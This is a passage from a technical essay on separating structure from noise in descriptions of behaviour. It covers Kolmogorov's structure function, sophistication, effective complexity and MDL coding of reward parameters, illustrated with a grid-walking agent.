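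Other pairs of goals can nearly tie even with more data. Suppose a third observer thinks that the walker likes to stay near walls. This goal takes 45 bits to state and leaves 21 errors in 1,000 steps, while the sun-avoiding goal takes 52 bits and leaves 20. The totals differ by about a tenth of a bit. Yet the two observers may disagree about whether a step was an error in as many as 41 cases, and they could expect quite different routes on a new grid. Total length ranks the two goals, but a tenth of a bit is too small a difference to make the ranking credible, so Dennett's conclusion holds here.

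Another way to break such ties is to consider how rational each description makes the agent seem. Brons (2019), in *Patterns, Noise, and Beliefs*, argues that a good report of someone's beliefs should avoid making that person seem irrational. For the walker, this principle favors the sun-avoiding goal even at 100 steps, because under that goal eight apparent blunders become sensible moves. The principle would also favor almost any goal that explains errors away, so it needs something like a penalty in bits to limit it.

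A tie between two goals is unlikely to last as the walker takes more steps, because their errors would have to add exactly the same number of bits per step. If one goal leaves an error rate of 2.0% and its rival 2.1%, the gap between the records grows by about 7 bits every 1,000 steps. Dennett claims only that a standoff between interpretations need not always end, and he may be right about people simply because they make a limited number of decisions. Jones and Brown may run out of data on Ella before either record is clearly shorter.

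## Which part of a description is structure and which is noise?

Total length can rank two goals, but it does not determine which part of a single description is structure and which is noise. An observer of the 100-step walker could extend the rule "heads for red" with "and makes its first error, a step left, at step 9". With a suitable code, this lengthens the rule by exactly as many bits as it shortens the list of errors. The observer could move every error into the rule this way, leaving the list empty, without changing the total length.

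In the 1970s, Kolmogorov proposed describing a string by a model followed by noise. Under his proposal, we choose among such descriptions by taking the one with the shortest model. He stated the idea for strings of zeros and ones and did not mention goals. Mathematicians now call the theory that grew out of it algorithmic statistics.

### The structure function

In this theory, a model of a string x is a finite set S of strings that includes x. K(S) is the length of the shortest program that prints every member of S and then stops. If S has |S| members, a receiver who has the list needs log2 |S| bits to find x by its position. The whole description takes K(S) + log2 |S| bits. Apart from a constant, this cannot be less than K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x.

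Kolmogorov's structure function gives, for each budget of α bits for the model, the fewest bits then needed to pick out x:

h_x(α) = min { log2 |S| : x ∈ S and K(S) ≤ α }

With a very small budget, the model can state little more than the length n of the string, so S is the set of all n-bit strings and h_x is n. With a budget of K(x), the model can state x outright, so S has one member and h_x is 0. In between, the curve falls by at least one bit for each bit added to the budget, because the sender can always cut the list in half and use one more bit to say which half contains x. The curve cannot go below the line K(x) − α, since the description would then be shorter than the shortest program. (Like most results in this theory, these statements allow for errors of the order of log2 n bits.)

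Where the curve meets that line, α + h_x(α) = K(x), so the two-part description is as short as any description of x can be. A model on the line is a sufficient statistic, the statistician R. A. Fisher's term for a summary that keeps all the relevant information in a sample. The simplest such model is the minimal sufficient statistic. The length of its description, α, is the amount of structure in x, and the remaining h_x(α) bits are noise.

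Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, describe how even the best model misses some of the regularity in x when the budget is below this point. With a larger budget, the curve runs down along the line, and each extra bit in the model copies one bit of noise, until the model is a copy of the data.

### Three strings

Take three strings of about a million bits each, with a length that has no pattern of its own, so that stating it takes 20 to 30 bits. The first is all zeros, and the second records flips of a fair coin. For the third, we write 010101… and then flip each bit with probability 10%. Leaving out the constant that depends on the programming language, the strings divide as follows:

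| String | Structure (bits) | Noise (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 20–30 | 0 |
| Fair coin flips | 20–30 | 1,000,000 |
| Alternation with 10% flips | under 100 | 469,000 |

The all-zeros string needs nothing beyond its length, so its curve drops to 0 almost at once. The coin flips also have a very short model, "all strings of this length". Their curve starts on the line and stays there, because a longer model can only copy some of the flips.

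For the noisy alternation, the model is "all strings of this length that differ from 010101… in this many places". Stating it requires the length, the alternation and the number of flips. There are about 2^469,000 such strings, so identifying the right one takes 0.469 bits per bit of the string. The curve stays near a million bits until the budget is large enough to state the alternation, then drops by about 531,000 bits and follows the line from there.

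By K(x) alone, the coin flips would be by far the most complex of the three strings, although they have no more structure than the zeros. Kolmogorov drew this distinction in a short abstract, which Vereshchagin and Vitányi reproduce as his only written record of the idea. He calls a string without a simple definition random in a "negative" sense. He calls it "probabilistically random" only if its curve settles into a slope of −1 at a small budget, as it does for the coin flips and the noisy alternation.

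### Sophistication and effective complexity

Moshe Koppel and Henri Atlan reached a similar split by way of programs. Koppel, in *Complexity, Depth, and Sophistication*, describes a string's sophistication as the size of the "projectible part" of its shortest description, and says that it formalizes how much planning went into the string. Their definition was for infinite strings. Vitányi, in *Meaningful Information*, gives a version for finite ones, in which the model is a function f and the noise is an input d with f(d) = x. If l(d) is the length of the input, then

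soph(x) = min { K(f) : f(d) = x and K(f) + l(d) = K(x) }

where the last equality holds up to a constant. Sophistication is therefore the length of the shortest function that still allows a shortest total description.

The function must also be total, meaning that it gives an output for every input. Without this rule, the universal interpreter, which runs any program it is given as input, would work for every string. The interpreter has a fixed length, so all the information about x would be in the input, and every string would have a sophistication of about zero. The rule excludes the interpreter because it gives no output for programs that never stop.

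For coin flips, f can copy its input, so the sophistication is about 0. Vitányi also counts the number of repetitions in a string like 101010… as noise. On that view, the 20 to 30 bits for the length in the table belong under noise instead of structure, but the difference is too small to matter in this theory.

The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd also wanted a measure that would be low for random strings, as *The Science of Murray Gell-Mann* (2019) recounts. Their models are probability distributions. They define the total information of a distribution E as

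Σ(E) = K(E) + H(E)

where the entropy H(E) is the average codelength of an outcome under E. Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008), in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, turned the proposal into an exact definition. They accept E as a good explanation of x if x is a typical outcome, with a probability not much below 2^(−H(E)), and if Σ(E) exceeds K(x) by no more than a chosen slack of Δ bits. The effective complexity of x is the smallest K(E) among the good explanations.

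Vitányi shows that switching from finite sets to distributions or total functions changes the amount of structure in x by at most a logarithmic term. *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence* (Bédard and Bergeron, 2022) therefore treats effective complexity and sophistication as essentially the same idea.

The amount of slack can matter much more. In a follow-up, *Effective complexity of stationary process realizations*, Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2010) let the slack grow in proportion to the string's length, n. They proved that almost every long output of a stationary process, one whose statistical rules do not change over time, then has an effective complexity of at most about log2 n. Their proof uses a model that specifies only how far a standard compression program, Lempel–Ziv, can shorten the string. For a long enough noisy alternation and a slack of 1% of its length, "strings that Lempel–Ziv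 shortens to below 47.1% of their length" is a good enough explanation. Because that model doesn't mention alternation, the alternation rule now counts as noise instead of structure.

Gell-Mann and Lloyd preferred to add constraints, which limit the models an observer will accept. A physicist might accept only theories that explain why the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, is close to 1/137. The constant then counts as part of the universe's structure, though another physicist might treat it as an accident. Effective complexity is a minimum over the accepted models, so a constraint can raise it but never lower it. Without constraints, Gell-Mann and Lloyd wrote, "every entity would come out simple!" This is nearly true for the outputs of random processes, but Ay and colleagues proved that some strings have an effective complexity close to their full length.

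### Why a short description fits the data

So far, the only reason to accept a model has been that it makes the description short. We would also like x to look like an ordinary member of S. Vereshchagin and Vitányi measure this with the randomness deficiency

δ(x | S) = log2 |S| − K(x | S)

where K(x | S) is the length of the shortest program that produces x from the list of S. For an ordinary member, nothing is shorter than giving its position, so the deficiency is close to 0. The all-zeros string has a deficiency of about a million in the set of all million-bit strings, because "the one with only zeros" picks it out. A fair coin is therefore a terrible model of a million zeros, even if a fair coin did produce them.

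Their main result connects fit with length. If β_x(α) is the smallest deficiency that any model of at most α bits can achieve, then

β_x(α) = h_x(α) + α − K(x)

up to logarithmic terms. In plain words, for each model budget, the shortest two-part description picks a model that fits the data nearly as well as any model within that budget. This holds for every individual string, whereas the guarantees of ordinary statistics hold on average or with high probability. It also holds when the process that produced the string is not among the models.

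The result is surprising because a model can fit well and still make the description long. For example, if S is the set of all million-bit strings except one other random string y, then the coin-flip string x is an ordinary member of S. But the program for S has to specify y, so the description takes about two million bits instead of one million.

*Algorithmic statistics* (Vereshchagin and Shen, 2016) explains why the observer can always remove such waste. If a model contains k bits of information that are not in x, then x must have about 2^k models of the same size and complexity. In the example, nearly every choice of y gives one. The paper proves that a string with this many models also has one that is k bits simpler and no larger.

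This is useful because no program can compute the smallest deficiency β_x(α), or even approach it steadily from above or below. For a single given set, a program can approach the deficiency of x from below, but this never guarantees a good fit. An observer can instead run all programs in parallel and keep the shortest two-part description found so far, which will eventually be the shortest there is. The observer will never know that the search is over, but doesn't need to measure fit along the way.

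### When almost everything is structure

Most strings, like the coin flips, have very little structure. Some have a lot, and no short model exists for which they are typical. Kolmogorov called such strings nonstochastic.

Vereshchagin and Shen show how to construct a million-bit string whose short description is all structure. They list all the sets that programs of at most 300,000 bits can print, and keep those with fewer than about 2^700,000 members. Together these sets are too small to cover all the million-bit strings, so we can take the first string in alphabetical order that is in none of them. To find it, we only need to know which of the programs runs longest before stopping, because every other program that ever stops will have stopped by then. Naming that program takes at most 300,000 bits, so the string has a description of about that length. Yet any model even slightly shorter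 than this leaves about 700,000 bits or more to specify. The only way to get a short total is to put the whole string into the model, so all 300,000 bits count as structure.

For the most extreme strings, which Vereshchagin and Shen call antistochastic, the curve falls with a slope of only −1 until the budget reaches K(x) and then drops straight to 0. If K(x) is 300,000 for such a string, we can erase any 700,000 of the million bits and restore them from the rest with a few bits of extra information. Vitányi proves that for every length n there are strings whose sophistication is within a few logarithmic terms of n.

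Kolmogorov doubted that such objects occur in nature, and later results support him. Vereshchagin and Shen show that a program with access to random bits will almost never print one. The probability that it prints a string with no model of at most α bits and deficiency at most α shrinks roughly as 2^(−α). Ay and colleagues show that, apart from some irregular cases, a string whose effective complexity exceeds a small threshold takes an astronomically long time to compute from any of its shortest programs. We are therefore very unlikely to meet a walker whose path is all structure in this sense.

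### From strings to walkers

For behavior, the data x is a history of moves, and the receiver has the map. An observer who accepts only models made of a goal and a planner imposes a constraint in Gell-Mann and Lloyd's sense. Each set the observer can use, instead of being arbitrary, must contain all the histories that a particular goal and planner make typical. With the constant-error planner, for example, one such set contains every 100-step trip toward red with ten errors.

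A set like this also gives a forecast at each step. If the walker has made three errors in the first 40 steps, seven of the remaining 60 must be errors, so the chance of an error at the next step is 7/60. Under these forecasts, the codelengths of the actual moves add up to exactly log2 |S|. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that sets can be converted to forecasts and back, up to logarithmic terms, so the theory also covers the noise models from the earlier sections.

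The number of errors is now part of the model, since it helps to define the set. The noise consists of where the errors fall and which wrong moves the walker made. The walker's earlier totals then divide as follows (again without the rule for finding routes):

| Steps | Model | Model bits | Noise bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Any move at any step | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 100 | Red, 10 errors | 8.7 | 59.8 | 68.5 |
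| 100 | Red, out of the sun, 2 errors | 58.7 | 15.4 | 74.1 |
| 1,000 | Any move at any step | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | Red, 100 errors | 12.0 | 622.9 | 634.9 |
| 1,000 | Red, out of the sun, 20 errors | 62.0 | 169.6 | 231.6 |

If these are the only models, the curve for 1,000 steps is a staircase. It stays at 2,000 bits until the budget reaches 12, which is enough for the simple goal, and then drops to 623. It stays there until the budget reaches 62, which is enough for the detailed goal, and then drops to 170.

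Bédard and Bergeron study curves with several drops like these. They call the model at each drop a minimal partial model, and prove that the height of the drop measures how much the fit improves. To find the height, we compare the new model with the old one plus enough copied noise to match its length. Copying 50 bits of the error list would have reduced the simple goal's noise from 622.9 to 572.9 bits. The detailed goal reduces it to 169.6 bits, so the drop is about 403 bits, which is also how much shorter the total gets.

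At 100 steps, copying 50 bits would leave only 9.8 bits of noise, compared with 15.4 under the detailed goal, so there is no second drop and avoiding the sun is not yet a partial model. At 1,000 steps, both goals are partial models. "Heads for red" captures some of the structure in the walker's behavior, and "heads for red while keeping out of the sun" captures more. An observer who uses the simple goal has an incomplete model, but the structure it captures is real.

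### What still holds when every model needs a goal

In the theorems so far, the observer can use any finite set. Vereshchagin and Shen also ask which of these theorems hold when the sets must come from a fixed family. They work with three conditions, and we can check each one for the walker.

First, a program must be able to list the sets in the family. The walker's family qualifies as long as every planner finishes its calculations for every cell on the map. Second, the family must include the set of all strings of each length. For the walker, this means allowing a goal that gives every move the same reward, so that no trip contains an error. Third, smaller sets from the family must be able to cover any larger one without much overlap. This condition usually fails for goals. The trips that head for red with ten errors form a very large set, and the other goals on the observer's list do not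 divide it into smaller sets with little overlap.

The main result about fit requires only that we can list the family. Within any budget, the shortest description that uses a goal and planner still picks a pair that fits nearly as well as any other in the family. This is harder to prove than for arbitrary sets, because the simpler model that replaces a wasteful one must come from the same family. Vereshchagin and Shen treat the search for that simpler model as a game in which one player presents sets one at a time and the other must mark a few of them. The second player wins if every string that appears in many of the presented sets also appears in a marked one. They prove that the second player can always win, and the marked sets are the simpler models.

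Without the covering condition, the curve no longer has to fall steadily, which is why the walker's can be flat between 12 and 62 bits. Choosing the model that leaves the least noise also becomes risky. When arbitrary sets are allowed, the smallest set within a budget fits about as well as the model with the shortest total code. But for the 100-step walker with a budget of 60 bits, the detailed goal gives the smallest set while the simple goal gives the shortest total, and only the choice with the shortest total comes with a guarantee.

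Hamming balls are one family that meets all three conditions, and they closely resemble a goal with errors. A Hamming ball is the set of all strings that differ from a central string in at most r places, much as a walker's trip differs from an error-free one. However, any string can be the center of a ball, while only some trips are error-free for a goal on the observer's list. Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that, for arbitrary sets, every curve with a slope of −1 or steeper belongs to some string, to within logarithmic terms. This is also true for Hamming balls, but the known margin of error grows to the order of √(n log2 n), which for a million-bit string is about 4,500 bits instead of 20.

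Restricting the models can also make structure look like noise. Vereshchagin and Shen describe a simple set of strings that lie so far apart that no small ball contains many of them. The set itself is a short model for a random member. But an observer who can use only balls will find no good model for that string, and it will look as nonstochastic as a string can. Similarly, none of the balloon goals in Orseau and colleagues' trials described the wall-following system well. A long list of errors may therefore mean only that the observer's goals are the wrong kind of model for the behavior.

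Vereshchagin and Vitányi warn that their results "cannot be directly transplanted" to the models of ordinary statistics. For example, an observer's code for goals rarely matches K(S). If the code uses 52 bits for a goal that a 10-bit program could describe, the guarantee about fit weakens by up to 42 bits. The guarantee also includes logarithmic terms and constants, which may run to hundreds of bits, so even the detailed goal's 403-bit lead at 1,000 steps may not be enough to settle the order. At the same error rates, the lead would be about 4,500 bits after 10,000 steps, too large for a constant of a few hundred bits to reverse.

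## Is the structured part of behavior a goal?

After 1,000 steps, the structured part of the walker's record consists of "red, out of the sun" and the number of errors. Calling this the walker's goal assumes that the record has a definite amount of structure and that structure in behavior amounts to purpose.

### Who decides which regularities count?

In *Effective Complexity as a Measure of Information Content* (2003), McAllister already questioned the first assumption, arguing that a string has no unique effective complexity because someone must first decide which regularities to count. For data about the world, that choice depends on the investigators' interests. Someone studying heat would count the walker's sidesteps as a regularity, while someone measuring foot traffic at the red marker might not. For a string with no physical meaning, its effective complexity is close to zero, equal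 to its whole Kolmogorov complexity, or arbitrary, depending on the criterion one adds to pick out the regular part.

A reply, *Effective Complexity* (2020), accepts that the value is not unique but holds that a well-defined context could in principle determine it. The value then reflects the investigation as well as the object. For the walker, the context would include the list of allowed goals, the code and the noise model. This position is reasonable, but it gives up on a boundary independent of the observer.

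Sophistication seems to offer a less arbitrary criterion: take the smallest model that still gives a shortest total code length. Bédard (2020), in *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication*, defends it as robust because different kinds of model, and different ways of selecting one, give nearly the same curve. But it is hard to decide what still counts as a shortest total.

### How a little slack moves the boundary

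Sophistication is the length of the shortest model whose total is within c bits of the minimum. The slack is needed because Kolmogorov complexity is fixed only up to a constant. For the walker at 100 steps, the tighter code for sunny cells (at most 15 of them, and no walls) gives the detailed goal a total of 67.2 bits and the simple goal 68.5. With 1 bit of slack, only the detailed goal is acceptable, so 51.7 bits count as structure. With 2 bits, the simple goal is also acceptable, so only 8.7 bits do.

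The change can be far larger. Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues (2013) prove in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* that for infinitely many strings, raising the slack from c to c plus a multiple of log c lowers the sophistication by at least three quarters of the string's length. In a million-bit string, at least 750,000 bits would then count as noise instead of structure. They conclude that a string's sophistication is a function of c, not a single number.

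This is compatible with the robustness that Bédard describes. Two curves with the same steep drop at slightly different places are nearly the same, but their values are very different at a slack between the two drops.

Other boundaries are less fragile. At 1,000 steps, with the original code for sunny cells, the simple goal's total is 403 bits longer than the detailed goal's, so any slack below 403 bits gives the same 62 bits of structure. An observer can report that range along with the answer.

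### Two attempts at a steadier number

Luís Antunes and Lance Fortnow suspected that Koppel's definition might not be stable, as *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) recounts, and proposed coarse sophistication, which adds the slack as a penalty:

csoph(x) = min over c of { soph_c(x) + c }

The slack a model needs is the amount by which its total exceeds K(x), so coarse sophistication is the minimum of 2K(S) + log2 |S|, minus K(x). It therefore counts each bit of the model twice, much like the variant in which Orseau and colleagues count each bit of the goal twice.

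We apply the same formula to the walker at 100 steps, measuring slack from the shortest record in the observer's code. With the tighter code, the detailed goal scores 51.7 bits and the simple goal scores 8.7 + 1.3 = 10.0 bits, so the coarse value is 10.0 bits. This is only 1.3 bits more than the coarse value with the original code, 8.7 bits. The ordinary value, which allows no slack, rises from 8.7 to 51.7 bits with the same change of code.

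The penalty still needs a weight, and the theory does not determine its value. With the original code, the preferred model switches to the detailed goal at about step 222. If each bit of slack counted double, it would switch at about step 168. Antunes and colleagues note that one can dispute the measure's robustness because slight changes in the weight can have drastic effects.

Coarse sophistication also gives odd results for the most structured strings. Suppose a million-bit string has a shortest description of 900,000 bits, all of it structure. The model "any million-bit string" is very short and requires about 100,000 bits of slack. The string's coarse sophistication is therefore at most about 100,000 bits, even though that model captures none of the structure. With 990,000 bits of structure, the upper bound would fall to about 10,000 bits.

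*m-sophistication* (Bauwens, 2010) introduced a related measure of the same name, more as a generalization of a parameter from an older proof than as a repair. Suppose we run all programs in parallel until one prints x and is at most c bits longer than the shortest program that does. The m-sophistication of x measures how many bits of information about which programs halt we would need in order to know that we had waited long enough.

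This measure changes little when we replace the universal probability distribution behind it with another. But it also depends on c, and Bauwens proves that for infinitely many strings, adding a constant to c lowers the measure by nearly the string's full length. A variant avoids an adjustable c by fixing the tolerance at a factor of two in probability. Bauwens also shows that no program can closely approximate m-sophistication or coarse sophistication by steadily improving a bound from above or below.

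### The choice of universal machine

In *The problem of Sophistication*, Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans raise an objection that these repairs do not remove. They argue that a property of the data should not depend much on which universal computer we use to define it. Kolmogorov complexity meets this requirement because switching computers changes it by at most a constant. The length of each model also changes by at most a constant, but that can be enough to move a model into or out of the accepted set, which can change the size of the smallest accepted model by any amount.

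They describe how this can go wrong in both directions. On some universal computers, every model that doesn't single out x itself carries a penalty of as many bits as we like. Only the models that single out x are then acceptable, so all of K(x) counts as structure.

On other computers, nearly everything counts as noise, even if we allow only total functions. Bloem and colleagues show this with an interpreter that stops each program after a number of steps given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that no ordinary program reaches the limit. The interpreter always gives an output, so it is total, and on some computers it is the selected model for every string that is not extremely exotic. For our walker, the marker, the route-finding rule and the dislike of sun would all be part of the interpreter's input, so they would count as noise, along with the errors.

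Bloem and colleagues think that unambiguously separating structure from noise is probably a "lost cause", though they call their arguments for this informal. In the abstract of *Two problems for sophistication* (2015), they write more cautiously that it "may be impossible to objectively quantify the sophistication". Their examples use contrived computers, which one could refuse to use, as Petersen does. But the walker's goal is only about 50 bits long, so even an ordinary change of language could matter.

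Even when the unrestricted theory finds a lot of structure, that structure need not resemble a goal. Bauwens (2009), in *On the equivalence between minimal sufficient statistics, minimal typical models*, shows that the smallest adequate model of a string with high m-sophistication contains the answers to a large part of the halting problem, the problem of determining which programs eventually stop. Those answers don't resemble something an agent wants, though some of these models also contain a lot of other information. Bédard likewise describes the structures in highly sophisticated strings as "full of halting information".

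### Structure without purpose

Goals are connected with short descriptions. A table that gives a move for each cell of a 15-by-15 grid takes 450 bits, and one for a 100-by-100 grid takes 20,000. Most such tables have no shorter description. "Head for red" takes 2 bits for the marker and perhaps 30 for the route-finding rule on either grid. Every policy fits some reward function, so the existence of one is little evidence of a goal. But if the reward assigns an unrelated value to every cell, its description grows with the grid, as the table does. A reward whose description stays short as the environment grows is therefore some evidence that the agent has a goal.

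This is not enough, however, because a walker that always moves left has an even shorter description, which also stays the same on any grid. Yet it does nothing to make sure that it can keep moving left. If it meets a fence, it bumps into the fence forever instead of looking for a gap. One could reply that moving left is its goal and that it is bad at pursuing it. One could also require that a goal concern the state of the world and not just the agent's own output, but people disagree about whether goals must do so.

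The amount of structure in behavior is a poor measure of how purposeful it is, because a daily routine can have a lot of structure and no compact goal. Suppose a walker repeats the same irregular circuit of 40 steps every day for 25 days, without passing any markers. A plain list of the steps takes 2,000 bits, but the observer can write out the circuit once in 80 bits and add a short instruction to repeat it, which leaves no noise. This is more structure than the 62 bits for the walker that heads for red and avoids the sun, but the routine gives us less reason to speak of a goal.

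Compressing past behavior also cannot reveal how an agent produces it. Two tic-tac-toe programs can make identical moves, one by searching through possible games and the other by looking up each position in a table. Any code will encode both programs' moves at the same length. If we change the winning condition and give both programs the new one, the searching program can adapt, while the lookup program keeps making the old moves.

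### Testing the restriction to goals

An observer who accepts only models made of a goal and a planner will always find something that looks like a goal, because the structured part cannot take any other form. This observer could describe the daily routine with a goal that rewards each step of the circuit in turn. That goal would take about as many bits as the circuit and would only restate the routine. The restriction to goals therefore needs a justification other than the fact that it yields a goal.

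One test is whether models with goals give a shorter total code than models without them, as in Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices. Suppose the walker that always moves left starts ten cells from the west wall and spends the other 90 of its 100 steps bumping into it. "Always left" takes 2 bits to name the move and a few more for "always". The goal "be at the west wall" predicts the first ten moves, but once the walker is there, going up or down would serve that goal just as well as bumping into the wall. Recording each of the last 90 steps therefore takes log2 3, or 1.58 bits, for a total of about 143 bits, so the code with the goal is much longer than the one without it.

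The comparison should also allow models that combine a goal with a habit. Suppose the daily circuit visits all four markers in a fixed order, by shortest routes, and that two moves are equally good at 20 of its 40 steps. Specifying the order takes 4.6 bits, the route-finding rule takes 30, and the choices between equally good moves take 20 bits a day. Over 25 days the total is about 535 bits, far more than the 80 bits needed to write out the circuit once. But an observer can use the goals to describe the first day in about 55 bits and then say "repeat". This combined record is the shortest of the three. Because it includes the goals, it also gives the observer a reason to expect a detour to the next marker if someone blocks part of the circuit.

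As with the agents and devices, the result depends on which goal-free models we allow, but it also depends on how much computing time we allow. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) build a time limit into the definition of structure. Among all the programs that can generate data and calculate its probability within the limit, they choose the one that gives the shortest expected two-part code. They call the length of that program the epiplexity of the data, and the expected number of remaining bits its time-bounded entropy. Such a limit would exclude Bloem and colleagues' interpreter, which may run for an extremely long time.

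Finzi and colleagues accept that this makes the boundary between structure and noise depend on the observer. Their examples include AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games and the learning method are simple to describe, but the trained networks are large. An observer with unlimited time could describe AlphaZero's moves by stating the rules and the method and rerunning the training. An observer with less time would have to include the network itself, or settle for a description that combines the goal of winning, a weaker planner and a list of exceptions. The time limit hardly matters on a small grid, where finding a shortest route takes almost no time, but in a game like Go it can determine whether the shortest usable description mentions winning.

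## How precisely should reward parameters be written down?

Every goal so far came from a list: one of four markers, one of sixteen route preferences, or some set of sunny cells. Many reward functions also contain quantities, such as how strongly the walker dislikes the sun. These are real numbers, and writing one exactly can take infinitely many digits. Adriaans and Vitányi, in *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code*, point out that even a coin's bias can be a number that no program computes. To write a two-part code, the observer therefore has to round these numbers and decide how much precision to keep.

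Suppose the path to red forks into two equally long branches, one in the shade and one in full sun. The walker comes to the fork 100 times and takes the shaded branch 90 times. With a Boltzmann-rational planner, and β set to 1 for now, the probability of choosing shade is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ))

where θ is the reward for the shaded branch minus the reward for the sunny one. The value of θ that makes these choices most probable is ln 9, or about 2.197. It gives p = 0.9, and the choices then take 46.9 bits, compared with 100 for a plain list. But the receiver also needs to know θ.

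### How many digits are worth writing

Suppose sender and receiver agree beforehand that θ lies between −8 and 8. Giving it to three decimal places means choosing one of 16,000 values, which takes 14.0 bits and brings the total to 60.9 bits. If they allow only the sixteen values −7.5, −6.5 and so on up to 7.5, θ takes 4 bits. The nearest value is 2.5, which gives p = 0.924, and the choices then take 47.4 bits. Rounding saves ten bits on θ and adds half a bit to the choices, so the total falls to 51.4 bits.

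We can work out the best spacing in general. Near the best value of θ, the codelength of the choices follows a parabola, so an error of δ in θ adds about n I δ² / (2 ln 2) bits. Here n is the number of choices and I is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probabilities respond to the parameter. For a logistic choice, I = p(1 − p), or 0.09 at our fork. If the allowed values are w apart, the squared rounding error averages w²/12. Over a range of width R, the parameter therefore adds

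log2(R/w) + n I w² / (24 ln 2)

bits in all. Halving w adds one bit to the first term and divides the second by four. The sum is smallest at w = √(12/(nI)), which is about 1.15 for the fork, so even our sixteen values were slightly closer together than they needed to be.

At the best spacing, the rounding term is 0.72 bits regardless of the number of choices, n, and the first term is ½ log2 n plus a constant. With k parameters, the total is about (k/2) log2 n bits. An observer needs four times as much data to justify one more binary digit per parameter. Finer digits would mostly describe chance variation, because even 100 choices determine θ only to within a standard error of about 1/3.

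The rule holds for regular models, in which every parameter setting gives different probabilities and a small change in any parameter changes them noticeably. Grünwald adds that, for a wide variety of models, almost any fixed code for the parameters will lead to the right hypothesis given enough data. But with 100 choices, the details of the code can still determine the result.

### Where the crude code wastes bits

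A common crude code states how many times the walker chose shade, then encodes each choice using that count divided by 100 as p. The count can be anything from 0 to 100, so stating it takes 6.7 bits, and the whole record, including the count, takes 53.6 bits. The error-count code from earlier takes 50.6 bits.

Earlier we traced this gap to codewords reserved for sequences with the wrong count, but we can also trace it to the precision of the parameter. The crude code offers 101 values of p, but 100 choices are too few to distinguish neighboring values. Using p = 0.89 instead of 0.90 would add only 0.08 bits. Grünwald therefore recommends spacing the values about 1/√n apart rather than 1/n apart.

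A coarser grid removes most of the waste, but the observer must choose which quantity to space evenly. One observer might use sixteen evenly spaced values of p (1/32, 3/32 and so on up to 31/32), while another uses the earlier sixteen values of θ. Both use 4 bits for the parameter. The last column gives the normalized maximum likelihood code, explained below.

| Shaded choices out of 100 | Even grid on p | Even grid on θ | Normalized maximum likelihood |
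|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 104.3 | 108.5 | 103.7 |
| 90 | 50.9 | 51.4 | 50.6 |
| 99 | 13.5 | 12.1 | 11.8 |

Twelve of the sixteen values in the grid on θ put p above 0.92 or below 0.08, so the grid does badly for the undecided walker and well for the walker that nearly always chooses shade.

This could mislead an observer comparing planners. As we saw with the mouse, a constant-error planner (parameter p) and a Boltzmann planner (parameter θ) are equivalent when there are only two options. Yet with the crude codes, the constant-error planner's description is 4.2 bits shorter at 50 shaded choices, and the Boltzmann planner's is 1.4 bits shorter at 99. These differences come entirely from the grids, so they are no evidence about how the walker chooses.

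Unnecessary bits in the model part can also lead a search for the best description to a worse-fitting model. Adriaans and Vitányi show that this may happen even when each new two-part description is shorter than the last. A shorter total guarantees a better fit only if the model parts are compressed as much as possible or the total drops by enough, and no program can guarantee full compression of the model parts.

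### Codes that state no parameter value

Refined MDL avoids the grid by using one code for the whole model. Grünwald judges such a code by its regret, the number of bits it uses beyond what the best value of θ in hindsight would have used. No code can have zero regret for every sequence, because the sender doesn't know the best value until the choices have been made and the receiver doesn't know it at all.

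The normalized maximum likelihood code, NML for short, makes the worst regret as small as possible. Psychologists also use it to classify people's decision strategies. It gives a sequence of choices x the probability

P_NML(x) = P(x | θ̂(x)) / Σ P(y | θ̂(y))

where θ̂(x) is the value of θ that makes x most probable, and the sum runs over every sequence y that could have occurred. The numerators alone add up to more than 1, so they can't serve as probabilities until we divide them by their sum.

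For 100 choices between two branches, the sum is about 13.2. Its logarithm is 3.7 bits, so our record takes 46.9 + 3.7 = 50.6 bits. The regret is 3.7 bits for every sequence, whether the walker chose shade 90 times or never. Grünwald interprets the sum as, roughly, the number of parameter values that this much data can distinguish. By that count, 100 choices can distinguish about 13 values of θ, while the crude code provided codewords for 101.

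NML gives the same answer whether we write the parameter as p or θ, because its formula contains only the highest probability that any setting gives to each sequence. The approximation for large n shows the same thing. For a regular model, the logarithm of the sum approaches

(k/2) log2(n / 2π) + log2 ∫ √|I(θ)| dθ

where |I(θ)| is the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, or just I(θ) when there is one parameter. The first term is the rule for digits again. The second reflects the form of the model, so two models with the same number of parameters can have different complexities. In terms of θ the Fisher information is p(1 − p), and in terms of p it is 1/(p(1 − p)), but the integral is π either way. The formula gives 3.65 bits at n = 100, close to the exact 3.72.

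The sum over all sequences is often hard to compute for models more complicated than a single fork. A Bayesian mixture, which averages the probability of the data over all parameter values with chosen weights, can be easier. The code length then depends on the weights. For the fork, equal weight on every p gives 50.6 bits, while equal weight on every θ between −8 and 8 gives 51.1. Weights proportional to √|I|, known as Jeffreys' prior, give 50.6 bits whichever parameter is used. For many standard models, the code they produce becomes as short as NML when n is large.

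A third kind of code, called prequential, encodes each choice using a prediction based on the earlier ones. Suppose the observer predicts shade with probability (shaded choices so far + 1) / (choices so far + 2). The first choice takes 1 bit. After 45 shaded choices out of 50, another shaded choice takes 0.18 bits and a sunny one takes 3.1. The whole sequence takes 50.6 bits regardless of the order of the choices, the same as with the equal-weight mixture on p. Without the added 1 and 2, two shaded choices at the start would give sun a probability of zero, and the first sunny choice would take infinitely many bits.

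According to Grünwald, the best two-part code for a regular model still comes close to NML when the model has many parameters, but people often use much cruder codes.

### Rewards that behavior cannot distinguish

At the fork we wrote down one number, the difference between two rewards. A reward function would normally list both rewards, and the planner has its own parameter, β. The probability of shade then depends on three numbers, but only through

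θ = β × (reward for shade − reward for sun)

Adding 5 to both rewards doesn't change the agent's behavior, and neither does doubling both rewards and halving β. A code that writes out both rewards and β therefore has many different codewords for the same behavior.

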